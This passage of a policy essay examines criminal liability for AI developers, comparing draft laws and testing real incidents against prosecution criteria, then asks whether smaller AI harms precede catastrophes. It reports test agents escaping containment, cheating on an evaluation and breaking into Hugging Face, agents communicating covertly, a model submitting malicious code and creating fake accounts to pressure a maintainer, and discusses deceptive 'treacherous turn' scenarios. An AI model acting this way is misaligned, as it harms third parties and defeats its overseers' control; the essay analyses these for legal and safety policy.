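Reports of the draft penalties differ. noze's *AI* gives one to five years in prison, or two to eight if the danger is to public safety or the security of the state. The newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore gives two to eight years without that distinction. It also reports that companies would face fines of 600 to 1,000 units, or roughly €155,000 to €1.5 million at the usual value of a unit. Gross negligence would be enough for a conviction but would carry a shorter sentence.

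According to these reports, the penalty for omitting safety measures depends on the kind of danger, not on whether anyone is hurt. A company that knowingly removes the human check from a system controlling railway signals could be guilty under article 437-bis even if two trains stop just before colliding. If the trains collided and killed passengers, prosecutors would presumably add charges under Italy's homicide laws, as they did after the ThyssenKrupp fire.

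The cabinet gave final approval on 4 August 2026, after parliamentary committees and the data protection authority had commented on the drafts and the government had changed them, according to noze's *Italian AI Act decrees* (2026). The final penalties may therefore differ from those reported in June.

### Harmful content in Britain and users' crimes in Florida

RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) describes amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill that the House of Lords approved on 18 March 2026. They would make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces content promoting terrorism, violence or threats to national security or public safety. For users under 18, the offence would also cover pornography and encouragement of suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Companies would have to assess and address these risks before releasing a chatbot.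 The maximum sentence would be five years in prison.

Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone acted on the content, which avoids the problem of showing that a chatbot caused a suicide. But a chatbot that answers millions of questions will occasionally produce something it should not, so the company's liability would depend largely on how far a proper risk assessment protected it.

The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act, which regulates internet services, and was expected to oppose the amendments in the House of Commons. In June 2026, RPC still described the amendments as a proposal that posed no immediate risk to developers.

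Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed on 8 September 2026 to prosecute companies when their AI systems take part in a crime. He was then investigating whether OpenAI was criminally responsible for a shooting. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that the proposal would cover any business that owns, controls or distributes the system. Penalties could include fines, restitution to victims and court-ordered monitoring. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* adds that the state could suspend a company's operations in Florida.

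Uthmeier's office did not publish a full bill or specify what the company would have to know or intend. The state legislature would have to approve any new law. The proposal, as announced, does not identify a base breach by the company. If a robber asks a chatbot when a shop is busiest, it is unclear whether the chatbot has taken part in the robbery, or what the company should have done to prevent it. A company could be guilty despite good safeguards, unless the final text requires fault or provides a defence.

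### Slabe's offence of failing to prevent harm

Darryl Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser in Australia, proposed an offence with such a defence in August 2026. Prosecutors would have to prove two things:

1. An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by law.
2. The defendant developed and deployed the system. Using it only inside the company would count as deployment.

The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent its system from causing, materially assisting or encouraging such harm.

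Slabe's proposal is modelled on a 2023 British law that makes a large organisation guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud to benefit it, unless the organisation had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. That law applies only if a human has committed a crime. Slabe's proposal requires harm instead of a crime, because an AI system cannot have the state of mind that most crimes require.

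Another solution, suggested by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis, is to treat an AI system's conduct as the company's own, like an employee's. Slabe objects that the company's guilt would then not depend on how good its safeguards were. Slabe also argues that prosecutors might need an expensive investigation to prove a pattern from which a court could infer a state of mind.

Slabe calls the new offence, in substance, one of negligence with the burden of proof reversed. Prosecutors do not have to prove the base breach, which is the failure to take reasonable precautions. If the evidence showed a 40% chance that a company's precautions were reasonable, a jury would have to convict under Slabe's offence, whereas under the usual standard it would have to acquit, because 40% is far more than a reasonable doubt. British workplace safety law already puts a similar burden on employers. American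 law also allows it in principle, since the US Supreme Court held in *Patterson v. New York* (1977) that a state may make defendants prove a defence if prosecutors prove every element of the crime.

Causation would also be easier to prove, because prosecutors would have to connect the harm to the AI system but not to a particular missing precaution. A company that had skipped an obvious test could be guilty even if the test would have found nothing.

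Slabe does not say how high the threshold or the fines should be. The period over which the law counts harm would matter as much as the number. The state laws count harm from a single incident. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, has a model bill on civil liability called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. It also adds up the deaths from all of a developer's models over 12 months and sets the threshold at 100. If a developer has a billion users and its models give each of them a one in 10 million chance of death in a year, about 100 will die, so the developer would reach the threshold in a typical year without any single disaster.

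The model bill makes developers pay for catastrophic harm however careful they were. Slabe has some sympathy for that approach in civil law but rejects it for this crime, arguing that convicting a company that did everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express.

### Starting from the breach or from the harm

The main alternative is a harm-aggravated offence in which prosecutors must prove a specific breach, such as skipping a required test. The two designs would treat the same events differently:

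| What happens | Law that starts from a breach | Slabe's offence |
|---|---|---|
| The company skips a required test, and nobody is hurt | Base penalty | No crime |
| It skips the test, and the system does serious harm | Higher penalty if prosecutors prove the link | Guilty unless it proves its precautions were reasonable |
| It obeys every rule but ignores an obvious danger, and serious harm follows | No crime | Probably guilty |
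| It takes every reasonable precaution and obeys every rule, but serious harm follows | No crime | Not guilty, if it can prove this |

The best argument for Slabe's offence is in the third row. Regulators cannot write a rule for every danger in a technology that changes every few months, and the American workplace crime does not apply when no specific rule exists. Slabe's approach also makes the company explain its safeguards, which it knows most about.

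The first row gives the best argument for an offence that starts from a breach. Slabe asks how many near misses society will tolerate, but the proposed offence would not apply to a near miss unless it did enough harm to pass the threshold. Slabe also wants a criminal court to decide whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta took reasonable precautions before their models broke into other companies' systems in tests. That would require a threshold low enough to cover break-ins whose damage the companies contained, and a threshold that low would also cover many minor accidents.

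A law based on breaches makes every company it covers pay for tests and paperwork, even if the company's systems are harmless, but companies know in advance what they have to do. Slabe's offence doesn't formally require paperwork, but a careful company would document every precaution because it might have to prove years later that its precautions were reasonable.

Slabe's claim that a responsible developer "would have little to worry about" seems too optimistic. A jury would judge the precautions after a disaster, when the danger is easy to see, and AI developers have few settled standards to point to. Some developers might hold back useful products to be safe. Because internal use counts as deployment, the offence could also discourage tests of dangerous abilities, unless the law made clear that a well-contained test is a reasonable precaution.

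A legislature could combine penalties for breaking specific duties with an offence of failing to prevent harm. Slabe accepts that regulators might punish a missed reporting deadline or a release without a required audit, whatever the company's state of mind. These penalties would apply to a near miss if the company had broken a specific duty, and the offence would cover serious harm that no rule had anticipated. A near miss would still go unpunished if the company had ignored a danger that no rule covered. Punishing that would require a general crime of endangerment, like breach of the British duty to protect anyone a business might put at risk.

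## Whether AI incidents so far would support a prosecution

AI systems have already played a part in deaths, injuries and break-ins, but probably none of the best-known incidents would support a conviction for a typical harm-aggravated offence. To get one, prosecutors would have to answer yes to four questions:

- Did someone break a binding safety rule?
- Did harm follow, of a kind that such laws count?
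- Did the breach cause the harm?
- Did the person or company have the required state of mind?

Most of the incidents that would not support a prosecution may fall short because the deaths and the clear safeguard failures happened in separate incidents. When people have died, somebody's own act has often come between the AI product and the death, and the company had broken no specific safety rule. Nobody was hurt in the incidents where a company's safeguards plainly failed.

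### The shooting at Florida State University

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there, with murder. A year later Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. He said Ikner had asked the chatbot about guns and ammunition and when campus would be busiest, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*.

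In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, the Florida Attorney General's Office cites the state's rule on accomplices rather than a safety law. The rule makes anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime as guilty as the person who commits it. Prosecutors using it would not need to prove an underlying safety breach, but they would need to prove a guilty state of mind.

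Uthmeier said that if a person had given Ikner the same answers, prosecutors would be charging that person with murder. But someone who answered the questions without realising what Ikner planned would not be an accomplice. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, explains that an accomplice must generally act with the purpose of helping the crime succeed. The law does not recognise purposes in software, so prosecutors would have to prove that somebody at OpenAI had that purpose.

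Two federal cases show how hard this can be. Staff at Backpage, a classified advertising site, rewrote advertisements for prostitution to disguise their purpose, and three executives were convicted at trial. According to prosecutors, FedEx kept delivering for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings. But it gave them the same service as its other customers, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. Just Security concludes that knowing about a crime and being indifferent to it is generally not enough.

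OpenAI looks more like FedEx than Backpage, because it offers ChatGPT to everybody and most people use it lawfully. But a chatbot writes each answer for the person who asked, which is closer to what Backpage's staff did for their advertisers.

Investigators seem to be looking for people at OpenAI who knew of the danger. They demanded the company's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on reporting crimes to the police. They also asked for lists of managers and ChatGPT staff on three dates, including the day of the shooting. Uthmeier said he would examine "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". Failing to do what one should have done is negligence, which might support a charge of manslaughter but does not make anyone an accomplice to murder. In Florida, manslaughter covers deaths caused by "culpable negligence", a gross disregard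 for other people's safety.

OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT gave factual answers widely available from public sources and did not encourage anything illegal or harmful. This is partly an argument about but-for cause, which is whether the harm would have happened without ChatGPT's answers.

Some of the alleged advice probably mattered less than it appears. Investigators say the gun was the former service weapon of Ikner's stepmother (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*), so he may have used the gun he could get. Advice about when the campus was busiest could have affected who was shot, but Ikner was a student and may already have known that.

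The criminal investigation was still under way on 8 September 2026 (Rohrer, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*). Uthmeier had said at the start that he was not certain OpenAI could be criminally liable, and the new penalties he proposed that day suggest he still had doubts about the existing law.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has meanwhile brought a civil suit against OpenAI under the state's deceptive trade practices law, accusing the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of ignoring safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). In late September he asked the court in a new filing to restrict OpenAI's development work (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). A woman wounded in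 the Florida State University shooting has also sued the company in federal court (DeBois, 2026, *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime*).

Ikner's own trial should reveal much more, because the evidence includes more than 200 messages with AI. The trial was due to start in October 2026 but will now begin on 8 June 2027, according to WTXL's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*.

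### An account that OpenAI had already banned

Prosecutors have better evidence of what a company knew in the case of a February 2026 attack in British Columbia, which killed eight people and injured dozens more. The suspected attacker had discussed gun violence with ChatGPT. OpenAI banned the account months before the attack, but the suspect opened another. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Michigan Public, OpenAI's systems had flagged the messages and employees considered telling the police, but the company decided not to.

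In this case, OpenAI staff had noticed a particular user and discussed whether that user was dangerous. But there seems to have been no base breach, because companies generally have no legal duty to report a customer's threatening messages. OpenAI has since said it is strengthening its procedure for referring accounts to the police.

If the law had required a report, a deliberate decision not to make one might have been a wilful breach. Prosecutors would then have had to prove that the police would have acted on the report and prevented the attack. That would have been difficult but perhaps not impossible, since prosecutors could have asked the police what they knew about the suspect and what they would have done with one more warning.

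### Suicides after conversations with chatbots

Families have sued OpenAI, Google and the role-playing chatbot company Character.AI over suicides. These are civil cases, so the families need to prove only that their claims are more likely true than not.

One of the first lawsuits concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died in February 2024 after months of talking to a Character.AI chatbot. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway let most of his mother's claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as speech protected by the First Amendment. A company would surely raise the same defence in a criminal case.

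The ruling did not decide whether the chatbot caused his death, because a judge considering whether to dismiss a case at the outset assumes the plaintiffs' account is true and asks only whether the law would then give them a remedy. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury heard the evidence.

The companies mainly dispute causation. In its November 2025 reply to the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, OpenAI said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Google says that its Gemini chatbot referred a Florida man to a crisis hotline many times before his suicide. His family alleges in a lawsuit that Gemini pushed him to carry out an attack near Miami's airport.

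Hotline referrals are evidence that a company tried to prevent harm, but they do not show that the rest of the conversation was harmless, because a chatbot could recommend a hotline 100 times and still encourage suicide in other messages.

A court can hold that one person's words caused another's suicide. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld Michelle Carter's manslaughter conviction. Her boyfriend had begun to kill himself and then stopped, and she told him over the phone to go back and finish. She knew what he was doing, and the evidence suggested that he would have lived if she had not told him to continue.

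A complete chat log might contain equally strong evidence that a chatbot's words changed somebody's mind. But Carter was following events as they happened, and nobody at an AI company normally follows a conversation live. Prosecutors would instead have to show that managers knew their product was encouraging suicides and still released it or kept it on sale.

They would also have trouble finding a base breach. California did not require operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm until January 2026, after both boys had died. Even that law is enforced through civil lawsuits.

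### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks when acting as agents, which take actions on their own to complete a task. It ran them in an isolated environment, with some safeguards switched off so that the results would reflect their true abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models got out of the environment and broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and data.

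The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Slabe writes that they also broke into at least one other company. Slabe cites an investigation by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 700 agents had taken part. The damage was contained, and Hugging Face worked with OpenAI on repairs rather than suing it. Slabe considers this a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on others in the industry.

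Nobody appears to have been physically hurt, but some laws also count financial losses. The cost of investigating a break-in and repairing the damage counts towards the $5,000 threshold in the federal law on computer damage, and Hugging Face's costs probably exceeded it.

The state of mind is harder to prove. The computer law requires someone to have intentionally damaged a computer or intentionally entered it without permission, and OpenAI says the agents' actions were unintended. A human who did the same things would have committed several crimes, as Slabe points out, but prosecutors cannot charge an AI system.

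The argument that OpenAI was reckless is stronger. Its report describes two earlier episodes. In May, agents used a piece of internal software in unexpected ways to communicate with one another, and in early July they compromised the same software and caused an outage. If managers knew what had happened and continued the tests without better controls, they arguably saw a serious risk and took it. If they connected the episodes only after the break-in, they were careless at most. Recklessness would not be enough under the computer law, but it could be under a law written for AI.

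OpenAI also says that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the break-in as unsafe. This could help prosecutors prove causation if a law had required the company to keep those guardrails on during tests. No specific rule seems to have required this, and it was sensible to turn some of them off, because a company cannot find out how dangerous a model is if safeguards keep blocking the model's attempts.

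State officials have used civil law instead. In August 2026 Alabama opened an inquiry into what the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) calls a "massive" data breach. Slabe reports that Alabama's subpoena relied on consumer-protection law and that 15 states had already demanded records and tighter controls. Several states sued OpenAI in October. Most of the main claims were about harm to children and deception of adults, but the states also accused the company of failing to control systems capable of unauthorised cyberattacks, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits From Multiple States Over Claims ChatGPT Harms Children* (2026).

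### Other tests that reached real targets

The break-in led Anthropic, a rival developer, to review its own tests. It found three intrusions that it had missed, from test environments that it had left unsealed "due to a misunderstanding". Meta disclosed something similar. A misunderstanding suggests negligence rather than a wilful breach. A failure can also go unpunished because nobody knows about it. Anthropic might never have reviewed its tests without the publicity about OpenAI.

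In the same month as the Hugging Face break-in, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and safeguards against cyberattacks off. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute reported in October 2026 that no harm resulted.

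A harm-aggravated offence would not apply without any harm. It is also unclear whom prosecutors could charge. Anthropic made the model, but the institute chose the test conditions. Slabe's proposed offence requires the defendant to have both developed and deployed the system, so it might cover neither of them. The institute is part of a government department, and prosecutors cannot charge the government itself under British workplace safety law, though they can charge individual officials.

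### The Cruise robotaxi and the false report

The crash in San Francisco in October 2023 comes closest to satisfying all four questions. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misjudged the collision, and the taxi pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured.

Cruise's report to the federal regulator left out the dragging. The company later admitted that the report was false and meant to influence the investigation. The case therefore had a clear base breach, a serious injury and a guilty state of mind. But Cruise wrote the report after the crash, so the report could not have caused the injury.

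The American vehicle-defects law might have applied to this case, because it covers lies about a defect that has already done serious harm. Prosecutors would have had to prove a specific intention to mislead, and also that pulling over after a collision was a safety defect that caused serious injuries beyond those from the first impact.

In 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. No criminal or suicidal user was involved, but prosecutors still found "no basis for criminal liability" on the part of the company. They charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. Just Security takes this as a sign that developers are hard to prosecute unless they could foresee the harm or ignored a known risk.

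### What incident databases can show

A prosecutor might look for better cases in databases of AI incidents. The best known is the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news reports. It recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*.

This total is a poor guide to how many prosecutions would be possible. It covers incidents from fake videos to fatal crashes, and an incident can qualify even if nobody broke a rule. Some entries describe allegations that no court has tested. An increase could reflect wider use of AI or more interest from journalists, so it does not show that each system has become more dangerous.

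Reports can differ even on basic facts. Michigan Public says five people were injured at Florida State University, Schneider says six, and WTXL reports seven charges of attempted murder, which can include people who escaped unhurt. A researcher adding up injuries from news stories would get a different total depending on which story they used.

Incident databases are probably least complete for near misses. Journalists tend to report deaths, but the public learned of Anthropic's three intrusions only because the company reviewed its records and disclosed them. A database can give prosecutors leads, but they would still need a company's internal documents to establish what rule it broke and who knew.

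### How well the pattern holds

The best-known incidents mostly fit the pattern. The deaths linked to chatbots came about through the actions of a gunman or a suicidal user, and the failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute injured nobody. But these are a few prominent, mostly American cases, not a random sample. There are also good reasons to doubt that the pattern reflects a lasting feature of AI.

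A person's own act does not always protect an AI company from liability, especially if the act was foreseeable. Companies now know that some users talk to chatbots about suicide and violence.

Legislators can also add the specific rules that are missing, as California has begun to do for companion chatbots. The British Columbia case might look very different if OpenAI had been required to report dangerous users. Prosecutors can bring a homicide charge without a specific safety rule. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fire in one of its Pinto cars killed three people, arguing that executives knew the fuel tank was dangerous and chose to save money. The jury acquitted the company, so the case shows that such a charge is possible but hard to prove.

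Knowledge should become easier to prove as warnings accumulate. In *People v. Knoller*, a California case that Just Security discusses, a jury convicted a woman of murder after her two dogs killed a neighbour. The dogs had threatened people or other dogs, or been out of control, in about 30 earlier incidents. The state's highest court later held that this kind of murder requires awareness of endangering someone's life. The woman had not wanted anyone to die, but the earlier incidents were strong evidence that she knew of the danger. OpenAI has called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot", so a developer whose agents escaped from a similar test today could hardly claim that it did not know this might happen.

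Finally, the second half of the pattern depends on counting only physical injuries. Break-ins cause financial losses, which a law could also count, as the computer law does.

These objections show that the pattern is not a permanent obstacle. They help less with past cases, because prosecutors generally cannot apply a new safety rule to earlier conduct. So far, the lack of a applicable rule and of the required state of mind has been at least as much of a problem as the lack of a suitable harm. The table gives the likely answers for each incident, based on what is publicly known.

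| Incident | Breach of a binding safety rule? | Harm that such laws count? | Did the breach cause it? | Required state of mind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida State University shooting, 2025 | None identified | Yes, deaths and injuries | No breach to link; ChatGPT's effect is disputed | No public evidence of it |
| British Columbia attack, 2026 | Apparently none, without a duty to tell the police | Yes, deaths and injuries | No breach to link; a report might have prevented it | Possibly, because staff discussed the danger |
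| Suicides of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, 2024 and 2025 | No specific rule identified | Yes, deaths | No breach to link; the chatbots' effect is disputed | Unproven |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | No specific safety rule identified | Probably, if financial loss counts | No breach to link; normal guardrails might have helped | Perhaps recklessness, but no sign of intent |
| UK AI Security Institute test, 2026 | None identified | No | No harm to link | No public evidence of it |
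| Cruise crash, 2023 | Yes, the false report | Yes, serious injury | No, the report came afterwards | Yes, for the false report |
| Tempe crash, 2018 | None identified against the company | Yes, a death | No breach to link, though the car hit the victim | Not established against the company |

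## Whether smaller AI harms will come before a catastrophe

The threat of punishment after a catastrophe may do little to prevent one. Punishing smaller harms could help if they come first, have the same causes as a catastrophe, and are punished in time for developers to fix those causes. Gabriel Weil's proposal for punitive damages depends on the same conditions.

Smaller AI harms will probably come before a catastrophe, but it is much less certain that they will share a cause with the worst disasters. Courts also usually move so slowly that much of the punishment for smaller harms would come too late to help prevent a catastrophe.

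### Why there may be many warnings

People who study AI risk use the term "warning shot" for a smaller failure that reveals a larger danger. One reason to expect warning shots is that many companies release models and each model may run as millions of copies, so a dangerous fault has many chances to appear in a weak or badly supervised system. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who disputes this argument, describes it as the claim that crude models will try to do harm and fail many times before any model is good enough to succeed.

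Abilities also tend to grow gradually. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that slightly weaker systems will already have had huge effects before the most powerful ones arrive. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that early arguments about AI safety often assumed there would be no meaningful warnings. It considers that assumption weaker now, partly because AI abilities have turned out to be uneven. A model might be skilled enough at hacking to escape from a test but not skilled enough to hide the escape.

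In many kinds of disaster, such as earthquakes and wars, small events far outnumber large ones. Suppose the number of AI disasters that kill at least *x* people is proportional to *x*^(−*a*), and that disasters happen independently and at a steady rate. Then the chance that the first disaster to kill at least *x* people kills at least *kx* people is *k*^(−*a*). The table gives results for two illustrative values of *a*, because there have been too few AI disasters to estimate *a*.

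| The first AI disaster to kill at least 100 people kills at least | *a* = 1 | *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 32% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 1 million | 0.01% | 1% |

In both columns, a disaster that killed a million people would almost certainly come after smaller ones. If AI systems become more dangerous over time, the largest disasters are even more likely to come late.

But the formula assumes that a single process produces disasters of every size. Bad medical advice and an AI system's escape from human control probably have different causes. If so, we could learn very little from a thousand deaths from bad advice about whether there will be a warning before an escape.

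### Why the worst may come without one

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn". An AI system with harmful aims has a reason to behave well while people can still stop it, and to act on those aims only when it is strong enough to win. Its good behaviour until that point would not be evidence that it was safe.

A catastrophe could come without smaller harms first, even if abilities grow gradually. To take control, a system would need to overpower people, deceive them, and judge whether it was ready. If it learns to deceive and to judge its chances before it can overpower anyone, it will wait, and its first attempt may succeed. If its judgement is poor, it will try too early and give people a warning. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to cheat on a test clearly did not wait. That is some evidence that smaller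 harms will come first, but a system that was successfully waiting would leave no evidence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt development of the most advanced AI, take the pessimistic view. "Superintelligences don't give warning shots," they write in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far surpasses humans.

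They accept that weaker AI might cause a disaster first, but expect people to draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say that they needed to build better AI quickly to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies might say that a more intelligent model would have noticed. A prosecution could have a similar effect, by giving developers a strong reason to block advice on weapons but little reason to check whether their models were deceiving them.

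Gwern objects that people will not take early warnings seriously, because a weak model's attempt to deceive or harm someone will look amateurish, like a threat from a small child. This would also be a problem for prosecutors, who would have to persuade a jury that a failure that looked silly at the time had revealed a serious danger.

With some kinds of misuse, the first success could be a catastrophe. A person who released a contagious pathogen could kill a million people without first carrying out a smaller attack, because the disease would spread from person to person. Earlier failures in the laboratory might hurt nobody.

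The two camps disagree less than they seem to, since even Yudkowsky and Soares think smaller disasters are possible. The more important question for criminal law is whether smaller disasters would share a cause with larger ones, and older industries have a lot of experience with that question.

### Minor injuries and major accidents

The best-known ratio in industrial safety comes from Herbert Heinrich's *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 similar accidents caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Many managers concluded that they could prevent major accidents by reducing minor ones.

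Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, disputed this idea in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011). Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio because his records have not survived. Manuele also pointed to insurance figures in which small claims had fallen much faster than large ones, which should not happen if both have the same causes. In Heinrich's defence, his ratio was for accidents of the same kind. Near misses on ladders may well help predict fatal falls from ladders, but not explosions.

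The 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City shows how much this distinction matters. Workers starting up a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid shot out of a connected drum that was open to the air, and its vapour caught fire. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

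A panel led by James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, then reviewed all five of BP's American refineries. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes two kinds of hazard. Personal safety hazards, such as slips and vehicle accidents, usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety hazards, such as leaks and corrosion, can lead to fires and explosions that kill many people. BP had become much better at preventing personal injuries, and it "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that its processes were safe too.

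There had been better warnings. The same drum had released flammable vapour at least eight times before, but BP investigated only three of them. Nearly every start-up of the unit since 2000 had involved abnormally high levels of liquid. A vapour release that does not catch fire may hurt nobody, in which case it would not raise injury rates or trigger a penalty for harm.

The refinery had also had many fatal accidents, and 23 workers died there in the 30 years before the explosion. In the last 20 of those years, ten people died and OSHA collected $77,860 in fines, less than $8,000 per death. OSHA's penalty after the explosion was more than $21 million.

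The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also found that OSHA's focus on workplaces with high injury rates had drawn attention away from rarer disasters. From 1995 to 2005, only about one in 500 high-hazard facilities had a planned process safety inspection each year. A penalty based on injuries could similarly lead AI developers to work hardest on preventing common and visible harms, such as dangerous medical advice, and to neglect the controls that keep a powerful model from escaping.

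### How nuclear regulators learn from events that hurt nobody

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission assesses safety failures even when nobody is injured. Under its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, staff review the reports that power plants must file when something goes wrong, and calculate how close each event came to damaging the reactor core. If equipment failed, they work out how much this raised the probability of core damage while the fault lasted. An increase of at least one in a million makes the event a precursor. The Commission calls a precursor "important" at one in 10,000 and "significant" at one in 1,000.

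U.S. nuclear plants filed 165 reports in 2024, according to the *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). Commission staff examined 24 of the events closely and classed nine as precursors. They added a tenth that no plant had reported in this way. In one case, a reactor in Texas lost its outside power supply, shut down automatically and switched to emergency generators. The chance that this would lead to core damage was about four in a million.

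The number of events is a poor measure of the total danger. There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the risk. On average, each of those two carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the others. A regulator who counted events without weighing them by risk could easily miss how much of the danger came from those two.

AI regulators could copy the duty to report, but the calculation would be much harder. Nuclear engineers know which pumps and generators have to fail before a core melts, whereas no comparable model exists for a chatbot. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) suggests that limited understanding may be one reason efforts to prevent AI harm are falling short.

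Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point using the 1967 fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could trace the fire to its probable cause, a damaged wire near a leaking cooling line. But when an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

This argument is strong for what happens inside a model, but weaker for the controls around it. If an agent escapes from a test, investigators can establish which barriers it got past and which remained. They can then tell whether the first barrier or the last one stopped it, even though they may not be able to calculate the probability of a catastrophe.

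### What forecasters expect

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) about AI disasters. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median answers. Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, has asked about smaller disasters. Two of its forecasts appeared in late 2025 on the page of a question by dschwarz and will_aldred (2023). They had asked whether an AI cyberattack would be widely blamed for a billion-dollar infrastructure disaster before 2025, and the answer was no.

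| Forecasters | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, late 2025 | AI malfunction that kills at least 100 people or does $1 billion of damage | Before 2032 | 80% |
| Metaculus, late 2025 | AI malfunction that kills at least 1,000 people or does $200 billion of damage | Before 2032 | 40% |
| Experts, mid-2026 | AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | End of 2050 | 62% |
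| Superforecasters, mid-2026 | The same | End of 2050 | 70% |
| General public, mid-2026 | The same | End of 2050 | 35% |
| Experts, mid-2026 | AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2050 | 1% if AI progress is slow, 5% if it is rapid |

The experts therefore think a disaster that kills dozens is far more likely than one that kills hundreds of millions. They gave a one in four chance that the smaller disaster, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Combined with the 62%, that makes the chance of the smaller disaster by 2031 roughly 16%. Metaculus's forecasts are much higher, partly because $1 billion of damage is enough to count in its first question.

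Neither set of forecasts shows that a warning is certain. Under the assumptions behind the earlier table, the two Metaculus figures imply about a one in three chance that the first disaster to reach the smaller size would also reach the larger one. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a post on the website LessWrong, reports an earlier forecast of 25% instead of 40% for the larger disaster, which would make the chance about 18%.

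According to the post, the Metaculus questions exclude disasters caused by human negligence, such as failing to monitor an AI system. Prosecutors would have the best chance of bringing charges over those disasters, so the 80% is not an estimate of how likely a prosecutable disaster is.

Another survey was much more pessimistic. Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. This is hard to reconcile with the 16% above, but the definitions differ. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* counts more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage as catastrophic, but also intangible harms such as the collapse of democratic norms. An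 intangible catastrophe might never cause an injury or loss that a prosecutor could include in a charge.

### Cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control

Smaller cyberattacks are already common. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, double the 2022 figure, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The median expert expects losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Forecasters also named cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure as the most likely sources of a major AI disaster.

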